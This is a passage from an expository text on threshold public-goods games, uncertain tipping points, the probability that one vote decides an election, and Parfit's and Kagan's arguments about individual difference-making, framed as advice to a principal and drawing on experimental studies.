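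These explanations matter to an adviser because accurate advice could remove some of the behaviour that makes large groups succeed. In Kopányi-Peuker's group of 103, the benefit was 10 euros and the cost of volunteering was 5. If each of the others volunteers with probability 0.21, the chance that none does is less than one in 20 billion. The adviser should tell a principal who knows this not to volunteer, even if the principal values the others' earnings as much as their own. But if the adviser told all 103 the same thing, nobody would volunteer and all would earn nothing. Advising everyone to follow the symmetric equilibrium for self-interested players would be consistent, but the group would fail half the time, and average earnings would drop from about 8.95 euros to 5.

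## When nobody knows where the threshold lies

The neighbours knew that two people could move the tree, but in many commons nobody knows the threshold. A fish stock may collapse once it shrinks below a critical size, and fishing fleets have to decide how much to catch without knowing that size. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, give the spread of antibiotic resistance and the build-up of debris in orbit as further examples. An adviser then has only a range of possible thresholds. If the range is wide enough, a self-interested principal should hold back even when everyone else is contributing.

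### What one unit is worth

Suppose ten players can each give up to 20 units, at a cost of 0.5 per unit. If the total falls short of the threshold, every player loses 20. Everyone knows the threshold is 150, and each player gives 15. A player who withholds one unit saves 0.5 but loses 20, because the total drops to 149. Withholding all 15 saves 7.5 for the same loss. Giving 15 each is therefore an equilibrium. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium, as with the fallen tree, so the players have to coordinate on the better of the two.

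Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200. If the players still give 15 each, they face a 50 percent chance of the loss. One more unit would raise the total from 150 to 151, which helps only if the threshold lies between the two. The chance of that is 1 in 100, so the unit is worth 20/100 = 0.2 to the player who gives it but costs them 0.5. The same is true at any total between 100 and 200, and below 100 an extra unit doesn't reduce the risk at all. Keeping everything is therefore a dominant strategy, as in the linear fund, and the only equilibrium is for nobody to give.

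Yet the unit is worth 2 to the ten players together, four times what it costs. If they all gave 20 units, each would pay 10 and the risk would be gone, but if nobody gave, each would certainly lose 20. When the threshold is known, a single unit can decide whether the players avoid that loss. Under uncertainty, each of 100 units lowers the chance of loss by one percentage point, and most of the benefit goes to people other than the giver.

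How wide must the range be for this to happen? Let L be each player's loss, c the cost of a unit and W the width of the range. A unit given within the range cuts the risk by 1/W, which is worth L/W to the giver. Giving pays if L/W is at least c, or

W ≤ L/c.

Here L/c is 20/0.5, so the dividing line is a range 40 units wide.

| Possible thresholds | Cut in risk from one unit | Worth to the giver | Worth to all ten | Giver's net gain |
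|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly (150th unit) | 100 points | 20 | 200 | +19.5 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 points | 2 | 20 | +1.5 |
| 130 to 170 | 2.5 points | 0.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 to 200 | 1 point | 0.2 | 2 | −0.3 |

When the range is narrower than 40, one equilibrium is for the players to give equal shares of the highest possible threshold, which removes the risk. Giving nothing is also an equilibrium, so a narrow range makes success possible but does not guarantee it.

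The dividing line also depends on the principal's aims. If the principal gives each of the other nine players' losses a weight of w, avoiding the loss is worth 20 + 180w, and the dividing line moves to a threshold range 40 + 360w units wide. At half weight, that is 220 units. This principal, like any whose w is above one-sixth, should give even when the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200.

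Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have the same effect. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the loss is equally likely to be 10 or 30, withholding the last unit still causes an average loss of 20.

### Behaviour on either side of the line

Barrett and Dannenberg tested both kinds of uncertainty in 2012 with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1 for a common pool. Every chip in the pool paid each member €0.05, and every member lost €15 if the pool fell short of the threshold. Before buying, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an individual amount. Everyone saw these figures, but neither was binding. The experiment was about climate change, but the instructions didn't mention it.

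When players knew that the threshold was 150, eight of ten groups reached it. Each of the other two failed because one player gave far less than they had pledged. When the threshold was 150 but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. Another 20 groups knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, and half were also unsure of the loss. Sixteen of the 20 bought so few chips that they were certain to lose, and the other four had at least an 80 percent chance of losing.

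A range of 100 is far above the dividing line in this game. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return, so the line is 15/0.95 = 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, therefore ran the game with ranges of 10, 20 and 30 and compared the results with those of two sets of groups from the earlier experiment. The table gives average totals for groups of ten, and the last column counts players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged.

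| Possible thresholds | Proposed total | Total pledged | Chips bought | Kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | 152 | 147 | 151 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 158 | 151 | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 161 | 151 | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 163 | 154 | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 166 | 158 | 77 | 18% |

Contributions fell sharply when the range of possible thresholds widened from 10 to 20, as the model predicts. With thresholds of 145 to 155, an expensive chip was worth €1.55 to its buyer. Four of the ten groups removed the risk, and the others had a 30 to 80 percent chance of avoiding the loss. With thresholds of 140 to 160, the chip was worth only €0.80, and no group bought more than 139 chips. There were only ten groups for each range, but the differences between ranges on either side of the drop are much too large to be due to chance.

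The model is less accurate about amounts. It predicts that players beyond the line will buy nothing, but many bought only their ten cheap chips. These purchases benefited other members by €0.05 a chip, though hardly any reduced the risk of the loss.

### Why pledges stopped meaning anything

The players who faced the widest range pledged slightly more than those who knew the threshold, and then bought half as many chips. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this to pledges serving different purposes in the two cases. If the threshold is 150 and the others are giving their share, a player who has pledged 15 does best to give 15, so the pledge is believable. With a wide range, each player gains when others give more, whatever that player intends to do. Pledging a large amount costs nothing and might persuade someone else to buy more chips.

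The players' answers to a questionnaire support this. Those who knew the threshold mostly said they had proposed what was best for the group and pledged what they meant to give. Those beyond the dividing line mostly said they had used their proposals and pledges to encourage others. With thresholds of 100 to 200, the group would have done best to buy 200 chips, but only 29 percent of players proposed that. The rest thought a lower target would be more credible and so more likely to get others to contribute.

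A player's pledge predicted that player's purchases fairly well when the threshold was known, but barely at all when the range of possible thresholds was 30 or 100. An adviser who has to forecast what others will do should therefore ask whether they will have an incentive to keep their promises.

### When the odds are unknown too

In those experiments, every possible threshold was equally likely and the players knew it. Real estimates seldom come with such clear odds. In *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) tested what happens when players don't know the odds either, a condition economists call ambiguity. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with €40 and could give €0, €2 or €4 per round, and everyone lost 90 percent of their remaining money if the group's total fell short of the threshold.

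Some groups knew that the threshold was €120. Others knew that it was equally likely to be any of 13 values from €0 to €240. In the ambiguous version, the same 13 values were possible, but a participant in another room had set the odds without knowing what they were for. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew the odds during the game.

Groups gave €121 on average with a known threshold, €101 with known odds and €83 with unknown odds. All ten groups reached €120 when the threshold was known, but only two did with known odds and none with unknown odds. Some of this decline was sensible. Players stood to lose a share of whatever they had left, so the more they gave, the less there was to protect. With known odds, the best total for a group was €100, almost exactly what these groups gave. Purely self-interested players would have stopped at €40 or less. The further drop to €83 is harder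 to interpret, because the difference between known and unknown odds was not significant in regressions that controlled for proposals and first-round giving.

First-round giving predicted a group's later giving well, with correlations above 0.7 in both uncertain conditions. Proposals predicted later giving only weakly when players knew the odds and not reliably when they didn't. One group facing unknown odds gave €6 in the first round and €26 in all, while another began with €14 and reached €118. Groups that start generously may have more generous members, so the correlation doesn't prove that early giving caused the rest. Even so, a player can judge what others will do better from what they have already given than from what they announce.

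### Warnings that narrow the range

Scientists sometimes learn more about where a threshold lies as it gets closer. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) studied this by having 40 groups of six play the same ten-round game for dollars. After the fifth round, some groups received an unexpected message that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

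| What players knew about the threshold | Average total | Chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 exactly | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The more precise warning clearly raised giving in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding the loss also rose, from 42 to 61 percent, but with ten groups in each condition this increase was not statistically significant. The less precise warning had no detectable effect on either.

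Even after the precise warning, only two of the ten groups gave the $132 needed to be safe. The groups' proposals were close to $120, the middle of the range, although a total of $120 leaves a 50 percent chance of the loss. To be completely safe, each player would have had to give $22 instead of $20. An adviser who reports only the midpoint of a range may encourage people to stop there.

A warning can also show people that more restraint is needed than they thought. For *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online to play a similar game in groups of five, with 40 tokens per player. Some groups were first told that the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that it lay between 135 and 165, or between 145 and 155. They gave much more in the remaining rounds,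 but only 28 and 36 percent of them, respectively, reached 150 tokens. Of the groups told from the start that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, 28 percent reached 150.

The warning arrived when players had little room left to respond. Five players could give at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so a group that had given 60 by then needed to give 90 of those 100 to reach 150.

Certainty didn't guarantee success in this game either. All the groups that knew the threshold was 100 reached it, but only 64 percent of those that knew it was 150 did. This may be because players had much less to gain from reaching the higher threshold. If everyone gave an equal share, reaching 100 left each player with 20 tokens, and reaching 150 left each with 10. A player who gave nothing in a group that failed ended with 4.

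These experiments don't give a general rule for how precise a warning must be. A range of 24 dollars was narrow enough to raise contributions in one game, while a range of 20 chips was too wide in another. The effect of a range depends on its width relative to the loss and the cost of preventing it. In the ten-player example, doubling the loss would double the width of the range that players could tolerate.

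### When uncertainty raises contributions

Uncertainty can also lead people to give more. *Discrete Public Goods under Threshold Uncertainty* (McBride, 2004) analyses a game in which each player contributes either a fixed amount or nothing. McBride's later work uses an example with five players, in which the expected threshold stays at three contributors while the spread of possible thresholds around three varies. The table shows how many players contribute in the equilibrium with the most contributors.

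| Possible thresholds, equally likely | Cost 15% of benefit | Cost 30% of benefit | Cost 45% of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3 or 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

When the threshold is equally likely to be two, three or four, a fourth contributor has a one in three chance of being pivotal. That is enough to justify a cost of 30 percent of the benefit, but not 45 percent. When the threshold is equally likely to be any number from one to five, each contributor has a one in five chance of being pivotal, whatever the others do. Contributing is then a dominant strategy if it costs 15 percent of the benefit, so there is no longer an equilibrium in which nobody contributes.

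McBride proves a more general version for threshold distributions with a single most likely value. If the distribution spreads out around the same average and full participation is still certain to meet the threshold, contributions will not fall as long as the good is valuable enough compared with the cost of contributing. This is because higher thresholds become more likely, which gives additional contributors a chance of being decisive.

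This is consistent with Barrett and Dannenberg's dividing line. In the ten-player example, players need to contribute 150 units when the threshold is known to be 150, and they can sustain contributions of 170 when it lies between 130 and 170. Contributions rise as the range widens, but collapse once its width passes 40. Higher contributions don't necessarily leave people better off. In the left-hand column of McBride's example, success is certain in every row, and uncertainty only adds the cost of one or two more contributors.

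McBride (2010), in *Threshold uncertainty in discrete public good games*, tested the idea with students in groups of five. Each had one token to keep or spend, and the good was worth either three or six tokens to each member. At the lower value, the predicted number of contributors fell from three to none as the possible thresholds widened from exactly three to anything between one and five. The actual average in the later rounds fell from 2.67 to 2.30. At the higher value, the predicted number rose from three to five, but the average rose only from 3.43 to 3.56. In the seven sessions where the range changed partway through, contributions moved in the predicted direction in four and in the opposite direction in three.

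The predictions for the widest range don't depend on what players expect of one another. Spending a token always had a one in five chance of being pivotal, so self-interested players would never spend one when the good was worth three and would always spend one when it was worth six. Players spent a token in about 50 percent of decisions in the first case and 70 percent in the second. Only one session used the lower value, but across all sessions, players were also more likely to spend when their own forecasts implied a higher chance of being pivotal. This effect was much weaker than self-interest alone would produce.

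People can also contribute more when a threshold is uncertain than when there is none. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, repeated their poker-chip game without any threshold or €15 loss. Groups bought 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when the threshold was between 100 and 200 and 151 when it was known to be 150. In theory, self-interested players should have bought nothing when the threshold was absent or uncertain. The extra chips bought under uncertainty seldom reduced the risk of loss, however, because only one of the ten groups bought more than 100. An expensive chip that didn't reduce the risk cost €1 and returned only €0.50 to the group, so some of the extra spending was wasted.

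### Advice about an uncertain threshold

Suppose an adviser serves one of the ten players in the original example, and the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. New measurements then narrow the range to between 140 and 160. If the principal is self-interested and expects the others to give 16 units each, the adviser should now recommend giving 16 instead of nothing, because each unit is worth 1 instead of 0.2. But the others have to know about the measurements too. If they still believe in the wider range and give nothing, the principal's 16 units achieve nothing, so publishing the measurements may be worth more to the principal than acting on them alone.

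Better information can also be a reason not to give. If the range narrows to between 190 and 200 and the other nine are giving 15 each, the total would reach only 155 even if the principal gave all 20 units. Unless the principal can persuade the others to give more, the honest recommendation is to keep everything.

People cooperate much better when they know the threshold, so an adviser could help all ten players by pretending to know it, but this would not be honest advice. Suppose the evidence supports only a range of 100 to 200, and the adviser announces a threshold of 150. If everyone believes it and gives 15 units, each player's expected loss, including the cost of giving, is 17.5 instead of 20. Announcing 200 would reduce it to 10. Either announcement would make each player believe that withholding one unit was certain to cost them 20, when it would cost them 0.2 on average. Announcing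 150 would also lead the players to stop giving while they still had a 50 percent chance of the loss. Anyone who discovered the truth would have less reason to believe the next warning, even an accurate one.

It would be equally misleading to say that the principal's restraint makes no difference. If the other nine players give 15 units each, the principal raises the chance of avoiding the loss from 35 to 55 percent by giving 20 instead of nothing. Giving 20 costs the principal 10 and is worth 4 to the principal and 36 to the other players combined. When nobody can estimate the odds, the adviser can still give the break-even point, which for a selfish principal is a 2.5 percent chance that another unit will be decisive.

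If measurement can't narrow the range enough, the group can change the payoffs instead. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade with countries that don't take part. In the ten-player example with a range of 100 to 200, a penalty of more than 0.3 for each unit short of 20 would make giving 20 worthwhile as long as the others did the same, and a penalty above 0.5 would make it worthwhile whatever they did. An adviser could honestly recommend either penalty to all ten, since each would pay 10 to avoid a certain loss of 20.

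## Voting and the value of a tiny chance of deciding

In the ten-player game, a selfish player needed a 2.5 percent chance of being decisive before another unit was worth giving, and no voter in a national election has a chance close to that. An election is also a threshold game, since a candidate who finishes one vote behind wins nothing. Nobody knows the threshold in advance because it depends on how many people vote for the other side.

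The economist Anthony Downs set out the resulting puzzle in 1957. Suppose the better candidate's victory is worth $100 to a citizen, and voting takes half an hour that the citizen values at $5. A selfish citizen should vote only if one more vote raises the chance of that victory by at least five percentage points. A single vote doesn't do that in an electorate of millions, so selfish citizens should stay at home. Yet most people vote in major elections. *Five Studies on the Causes and Consequences of Voter Turnout* (Fowler 2013) puts abstention in the 2008 US presidential election at 38 percent of eligible citizens.

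As in the volunteer's dilemma, everybody staying at home isn't an equilibrium, so some people should turn out. With these numbers, though, only a few dozen would, even in an evenly divided country.

### Why estimates of the chance differ so much

John Banzhaf's 1965 analysis implies that a vote's chance of being decisive is roughly 1 in the square root of the number of voters, or about 1 in 11,000 for the 122 million people who voted in the 2004 US presidential election. In 2011, the philosopher Jason Brennan estimated the chance at about 1 in 10^2,659 for an election of the same size.

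Both figures come from the same model, which treats every vote as an independent toss of the same coin, as Ord (2023) explains in *Casting the Decisive Vote*. The more voters there are, the closer a candidate's share tends to be to its expected value. With a million voters, the standard deviation of that share is only 0.05 percentage points. If each voter has exactly a 50 percent chance of backing the candidate, as Banzhaf assumed, a tie is the most likely result, with a chance of about 1 in 1,250. If each has a 50.5 percent chance, as Brennan assumed, a tie is ten standard deviations from the expected result, and its chance drops to about 1 in 6.5 × 10^24.

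Real forecasters never know the expected share that precisely. In Brennan's example, the trailing candidate is only one point behind, yet Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, calculates that on this model the candidate is about as likely to win or tie as a one-in-a-million event is to happen 442 times in a row. If a forecaster instead thinks the share is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60 percent, the chance of a tie among a million voters is 1 in 200,000.

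Near-ties also happen far more often than Brennan's figure implies. In the 1985 election in the Australian state of Victoria, where about 2.5 million people voted, control of the upper house depended on a single vote in one province. Fowler cites a count of two exact ties in 40,036 contested elections for US state legislatures between 1968 and 1989.

Forecasts based on polls do not require assuming a vote share. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated, a week before the 2008 US presidential election, the chance that each state would be necessary for victory in the electoral college, and multiplied it by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. This gave the average American voter a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election, and voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado a chance of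 about 1 in 10 million.

### A lower bound from a single forecast

Ord derives a minimum for the chance that one vote decides an election from the number of voters and the underdog's chance of winning. Suppose an even number n of other people each vote for one of two candidates. A forecaster assigns a probability to each possible result, and these probabilities have a single peak, so results further from the peak are less likely.

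The peak can't be on both sides of a tie. On the side without it, results become more likely, or at least no less likely, as they approach the tie. That side contains n/2 results, all of them wins for the same candidate. Their combined probability is at least the underdog's chance of winning, u, because the other candidate's chance is higher still. A tie is at least as likely as any of these results, so it must be at least as likely as their average:

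π ≥ u ÷ (n/2) = 2u/n.

If the candidates have equal chances of winning, the bound is 1 in n. If the underdog has a 10 percent chance, it is 1 in 5n, and at 1 percent it is 1 in 50n. Anyone who thinks an underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning among a million voters must therefore give each vote at least a 1 in 5 million chance of being decisive, provided their forecast has a single peak.

The bound is weak in one-sided races, where u is tiny. In the comments on his blog post *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, the statistician Andrew Gelman says that the chance of a tied presidential vote in California is much less than 1 in 20 million, although only 15 to 20 million people vote there. The formula also applies only to a simple majority vote between two candidates. For a parliament with equal constituencies, Ord applies it once to the constituency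 and once to the contest between constituencies, then multiplies the results. The US electoral college needs a separate model because states have different numbers of electors.

### Advice for two principals

Suppose two principals live in a country with a million voters. Both think electing the better candidate would be worth $100 to every citizen. One cares only about their own $100, and the other counts everyone's gain equally, for a total of $100 million.

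| Assumption about the vote | Chance that a vote is decisive | Worth to the selfish principal | Worth to the public-spirited principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each voter has exactly a 50% chance of backing the candidate | 1 in 1,250 | $0.08 | $80,000 |
| Any share from 40% to 60% is equally likely | 1 in 200,000 | $0.0005 | $500 |
| Single peak, underdog has a 10% chance | at least 1 in 5 million | at least $0.00002 | at least $20 |
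| Each voter has exactly a 50.5% chance | 1 in 6.5 × 10^24 | almost nothing | almost nothing |

The selfish principal should stay at home whichever row is right, since even eight cents is less than half an hour of their time is worth. The advice to the public-spirited principal depends on the model. An adviser who relied on Brennan's assumption would tell them not to vote, but the lower bound alone is enough to recommend voting if voting costs $5.

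The $20 is the difference in value between voting for the better candidate and voting for the rival. Compared with staying at home, voting for the better candidate is worth half as much, because a coin toss would settle a tied election the right way half the time. The resulting $10 still exceeds the $5 cost. For a principal who gave strangers slightly more than half weight, the value of voting would only just exceed the cost.

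The principal also has to pick the right candidate. If electing the wrong one would cost every citizen $100, a principal who is only 60 percent sure which candidate is better has an expected gain of $2 from voting, instead of the $10 they would have if they were certain. They should stay at home or find out more about the candidates.

The size of the electorate matters much less to the public-spirited principal than to the selfish one. If the country had 100 million voters, the lower bound would be 100 times smaller but the total gain would be 100 times larger. Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, conclude that for people who care about others, the expected value of voting hardly depends on the number of voters. They also find that feedback keeps turnout steady, because when fewer people vote, each vote is more likely to be decisive and voting becomes more attractive.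 Gelman (2008, *Voting*) agreed in a letter to the online magazine Salon that it is irrational to vote in the hope of a $300 tax cut. A 1 in 60 million chance of $300 is worth $0.000005.

### Barnett's argument and a reply

Barnett uses stronger assumptions than Ord to argue that voting is often worth its cost. His argument has five premises:

1. A citizen who counts everyone's interests equally should vote if the expected benefit to everyone exceeds the cost.
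2. Electing the better candidate benefits citizens by more than twice the cost of voting, on average.
3. The trailing candidate has at least a 10 percent chance of winning.
4. If the leading candidate doesn't get a majority, there is at least an even chance that they come within ten points of the rival.
5. The leading candidate is at least as likely to get exactly half the vote as to get any particular smaller share.

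With a million other voters, the leader has at least a 10 percent chance of failing to get a majority, and therefore at least a 5 percent chance of getting between 45 and 50 percent of the vote. That range contains about 50,000 possible results. A tie is at least as likely as any other result in the range, so its chance is at least 5 percent divided by 50,000, or 1 in a million. This is five times Ord's bound. In general, if the chance of a tie is at least 1/n, the expected benefit of voting is at least ½ × (1/n) × n × b = b/2, which exceeds the cost c when b > 2c.

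To support the premise about benefits, Barnett notes that US federal revenue is about $10,000 per citizen. If one candidate would spend that money 5 percent more efficiently, electing them would be worth $500 per citizen. For the premise about narrow defeats, he looks at US Senate races from 2010 to 2018. The leader in the polls lost 12 times, and in 11 of those races the margin was within ten points.

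Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, accept most of this but dispute the fifth premise. Suppose polls put a candidate at 52 percent, but if pollsters missed a group of voters, the true figure is about 48. A result of 48 percent may then be more likely than 50. A terrorist attack just before polling day, or an influential figure whose followers all switch sides, could have a similar effect. They also cite a 2014 forecast of the US Senate in which the Republicans were most likely to win 52 seats, but were more likely to win 49 or 50 than 51. However, that forecast counted seats in a small chamber, so it is weak evidence about elections with millions of votes.

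A dip between two peaks doesn't necessarily make a decisive vote very unlikely. Suppose the expected share is equally likely to be 48 or 52 percent, and the result varies around it with a standard deviation of one point. The fifth premise is then false, but the chance of a tie among a million voters is still about 1 in 185,000. It falls below 1 in a million only if the standard deviation is less than about 0.7 points, so the polls would have to be remarkably accurate apart from the one possible error. Liron and Enoch acknowledge that nobody has measured how often the premise fails. Their cases show that Barnett's conclusion needs checking for each election, but it can still hold in many of those cases.

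Some people would reject the calculation because it gives weight to a chance as small as 1 in 100 million. Barnett replies with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If each component of every nuclear reactor had a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophic failure each day, and engineers ignored risks that small, there would soon be a catastrophe. This is a strong argument against ignoring small chances that many people or machines face repeatedly. It doesn't settle whether a single person must act on a small chance of something that will almost certainly never happen in their lifetime.

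### Voting from duty or to express a view

In 1968, the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term to Downs's calculation. In their version, a citizen votes if

P × B + D > C,

where P is the pivot probability, B and C are the benefit and the cost, and D is whatever the citizen gets from the act of voting itself. D may be the satisfaction of doing one's duty. Other writers have suggested that people vote to express a preference, to share in a victory or to show respect for democracy. Since P × B is almost zero for a selfish voter, turnout then depends on whether D exceeds C.

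This removes the paradox but explains little by itself, because a suitable value of D can account for any level of turnout. It does imply that people who vote from duty alone will vote just as readily in a landslide as in a close race. In a less simple account of duty, a model by Feddersen and Sandroni, citizens follow the rule that would be best if everyone on their side followed it. Under that rule, more people should vote when the race is close, so closeness affects whether people vote even when they know they won't decide the election.

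An honest adviser should treat a sense of duty as one of the principal's aims, like the enjoyment of giving. The adviser would be wrong to tell a dutiful principal that voting is pointless merely because P is tiny. Saying so can also weaken the sense of duty. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment in which Blais and Young taught randomly chosen students about the paradox of voting. Turnout fell by seven percentage points, which Blais and Young attributed to a weaker sense of duty.

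### Telling people that a race is close

Turnout tends to be higher in close elections, but campaign spending and news coverage are too, so the pattern doesn't show that voters are responding to their chance of being decisive. Two groups of researchers therefore gave randomly chosen voters information about how close a race was.

An election for the Massachusetts state legislature in November 2010 ended in an exact tie, with 6,587 votes for each of the two main candidates. The state held a new election the following May. Enos and Fowler (2014), in *Pivotality and Turnout*, used the new election to test whether telling voters about the tie would raise turnout. Student volunteers phoned registered voters in the district during the last three days before the vote. In half of the calls, they only reminded the voter of the election. In the other half, they added that the last election had been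 tied, that one more or one fewer vote would have changed the result, and that the new race was likely to be close. Only 41 percent of people in a separate phone survey already knew about the tie. Fowler's thesis reports the effect of the extra information on turnout.

| Group | People | Effect on turnout |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to either call | 11,361 | +0.6 points |
| People who took the call | 936 | +1.2 points |
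| Took the call and hadn't known about the election | 317 | +5.2 points |
| Hadn't known, and voted in at least three of the last nine elections | 139 | +18.5 points |
| Hadn't known, and voted in two or fewer | 178 | +1.8 points |

Only the effect on the 139 frequent voters was statistically significant, and a result from such a small subgroup needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Volunteers got through to only about a fifth of the numbers they called, which weakens the first comparison. Among people who took the call, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 5 points to a rise of about 7. The callers didn't ask afterwards whether people believed their votes were more likely to matter. The race was indeed close, decided by 56 votes, but only 20 percent of the district's residents voted, compared with 33 percent in November.

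Gerber and colleagues measured beliefs as well as turnout. Before the 2010 elections for governor in 13 US states, they surveyed 6,705 registered voters online. Half saw a real poll showing a close race (an average margin of 2.3 points), and the rest saw a real poll showing a wide gap (16.3 points on average).

Before seeing a poll, the median respondent gave a 10 percent chance that the margin would be under 100 votes. Among those asked about a margin under 1,000 votes, the median was 20 percent. In contested governors' races since 1950, the actual frequencies were about 0.1 and 1 percent. Respondents with a master's degree or doctorate gave medians of 5 and 10 percent, which were also far too high.

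The polls changed these beliefs. People who saw the close poll predicted a margin 2.8 points smaller than those who saw the wide gap, and put the chance of a very close result about 2.5 points higher. Yet according to official records, 71.9 percent of the close-poll group voted, compared with 72.1 percent of the wide-gap group.

In 2014, Gerber and colleagues repeated the test with postcards to about 125,000 people in seven states. Turnout was 53.8 percent among people whose postcard showed a close poll and 53.5 percent among those whose postcard showed a wider gap. The data rule out an increase of more than 0.8 points. Whether a postcard forecast a low or high number of voters made no significant difference either.

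These experiments are good evidence that telling people a race is close does little to raise turnout, but weaker evidence that voters ignore consequences. By Gerber and colleagues' rough conversion, a 10 percent chance of a margin under 100 votes means about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being decisive. A selfish voter with $100 at stake should value that chance at about ten cents, and a close poll adds two or three cents. Someone who counts the gains of a million citizens should value it at about $100,000, and so already had ample reason to vote. In either case, the poll should change few decisions. Neither experiment tested what happens when an adviser replaces the inflated estimate with an accurate one.

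### How far a commons resembles an election

Ord's reasoning also applies to a commons with a sharp threshold. Suppose a town of a million households will avoid water rationing this summer if two-thirds of them cut their use. The forecast has a single peak, and the chance of success is 10 percent. The bound is then 0.1 ÷ (⅔ × 1,000,000), or about 1 in 6.7 million. If avoiding rationing is worth $100 to each household, one household's restraint is worth at least $15 to the town. The bound doesn't need to be halved, because a household that supplies the last cut turns certain failure into success.

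Restraint may require giving up much more than half an hour, however. A household that would have to let a $200 garden die needs a better chance of deciding the outcome than the bound guarantees. If hardly anyone is cutting back and success has only a one-in-a-million chance, the bound on what one household's restraint is worth to the town drops to $0.00015. If households copy their neighbours, the forecast may also have two widely separated peaks, one where nearly all of them cut back and one where hardly any do. Unlike in an election, nobody is contributing to the opposite outcome. Unnecessary restraint wastes only the household's own effort, whereas a mistaken vote can put the worse candidate in office.

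The analogy fails altogether if there is no sharp threshold. When every litre saved simply leaves the reservoir slightly fuller, each household is certain to make a tiny difference, as in the linear fund.

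## Whether an act that changes nothing visible still makes a difference

Parfit (1984) argues in *Reasons and Persons* that people can have a reason to act even when the effect on each person is too small to notice. Many people assume otherwise when they conclude that they have no reason to save a litre of water because it makes no visible difference to the reservoir. Parfit's argument is addressed to people who care about others, so it doesn't depend on the household benefiting from its own saving.

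### Parfit's five mistakes

One mistake is to credit each person with an equal share of what a group achieves. Parfit compares two versions of a case in which floodwater has trapped 100 miners, and the weight of four people on a platform will raise the lift that brings them out.

| Other available rescuers | Principal's equal share | Miners who die if the principal doesn't join | Lives the principal could save elsewhere |
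|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | 25 | 100 | 50 |

A principal who counted only their share of the lives saved would join a rescue that already had four other rescuers, and ten people elsewhere would die needlessly. With only three other rescuers, the principal would go elsewhere and save 50 people, leaving 100 to die. Parfit's rule is to compare what would happen if the principal acts with what would happen otherwise. When exactly four people are available, each makes a difference of 100 lives, although together they save only 100. The differences that individuals make therefore don't have to add up to what the group achieves.

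It is also a mistake to ignore tiny chances, as some people do with voting, or to ignore tiny or imperceptible effects. Parfit imagines 1,000 wounded men suffering from thirst in a desert, and 1,000 other people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little to notice. If all 1,000 people kept their water for that reason, the men would get nothing. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear fund.

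The remaining mistake is to consider only the effects of single acts. If two people shoot a victim at the same moment and either shot would have killed, neither person made a difference to whether the victim died. Parfit concludes that both still acted wrongly, because together they harmed the victim. He applies similar reasoning to good deeds, but only for people who believe enough others will join in, and only if the group is not already large enough. If the water cart is full, another pint will run down the drain. His advice therefore depends on a forecast of what others will do, as it did with the fallen tree.

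### The butcher's order

Many harms are less evenly spread than the water. A butcher doesn't order another chicken each time a customer buys one, so a single purchase usually changes nothing on the farm. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that someone who cares about the birds should still not buy one. His argument has four premises:

1. If many acts together do harm, there is some point at which one more act makes things worse.
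2. A butcher orders about T more chickens for every T sold.
3. A shopper doesn't know how close the day's sales will be to a multiple of T.
4. People who can't know what an act will do should go by its expected effect.

If T is 25, the shopper has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect is 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken. If T were 10,000, the chance would be smaller and the order larger, but the expected effect would still be one chicken. This is also the average effect of a purchase, because the shop orders about as many chickens as it sells. Kagan assumes that a factory-farmed chicken suffers more than its buyer enjoys eating it, so the purchase does more harm than good in expectation.

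Kagan points out that whether a customer makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on who buys the 25th chicken. If a shop orders one crate for every 25 chickens sold and 67 people each buy a chicken, it orders two crates, as it would have done for 66. Even the 50th customer made no difference, because without them the 51st would have been the 50th. If 150 people buy, the shop orders six crates, but it would have ordered only five if any one of them had not bought. A customer is pivotal when the number of other buyers is one short of a multiple of 25.

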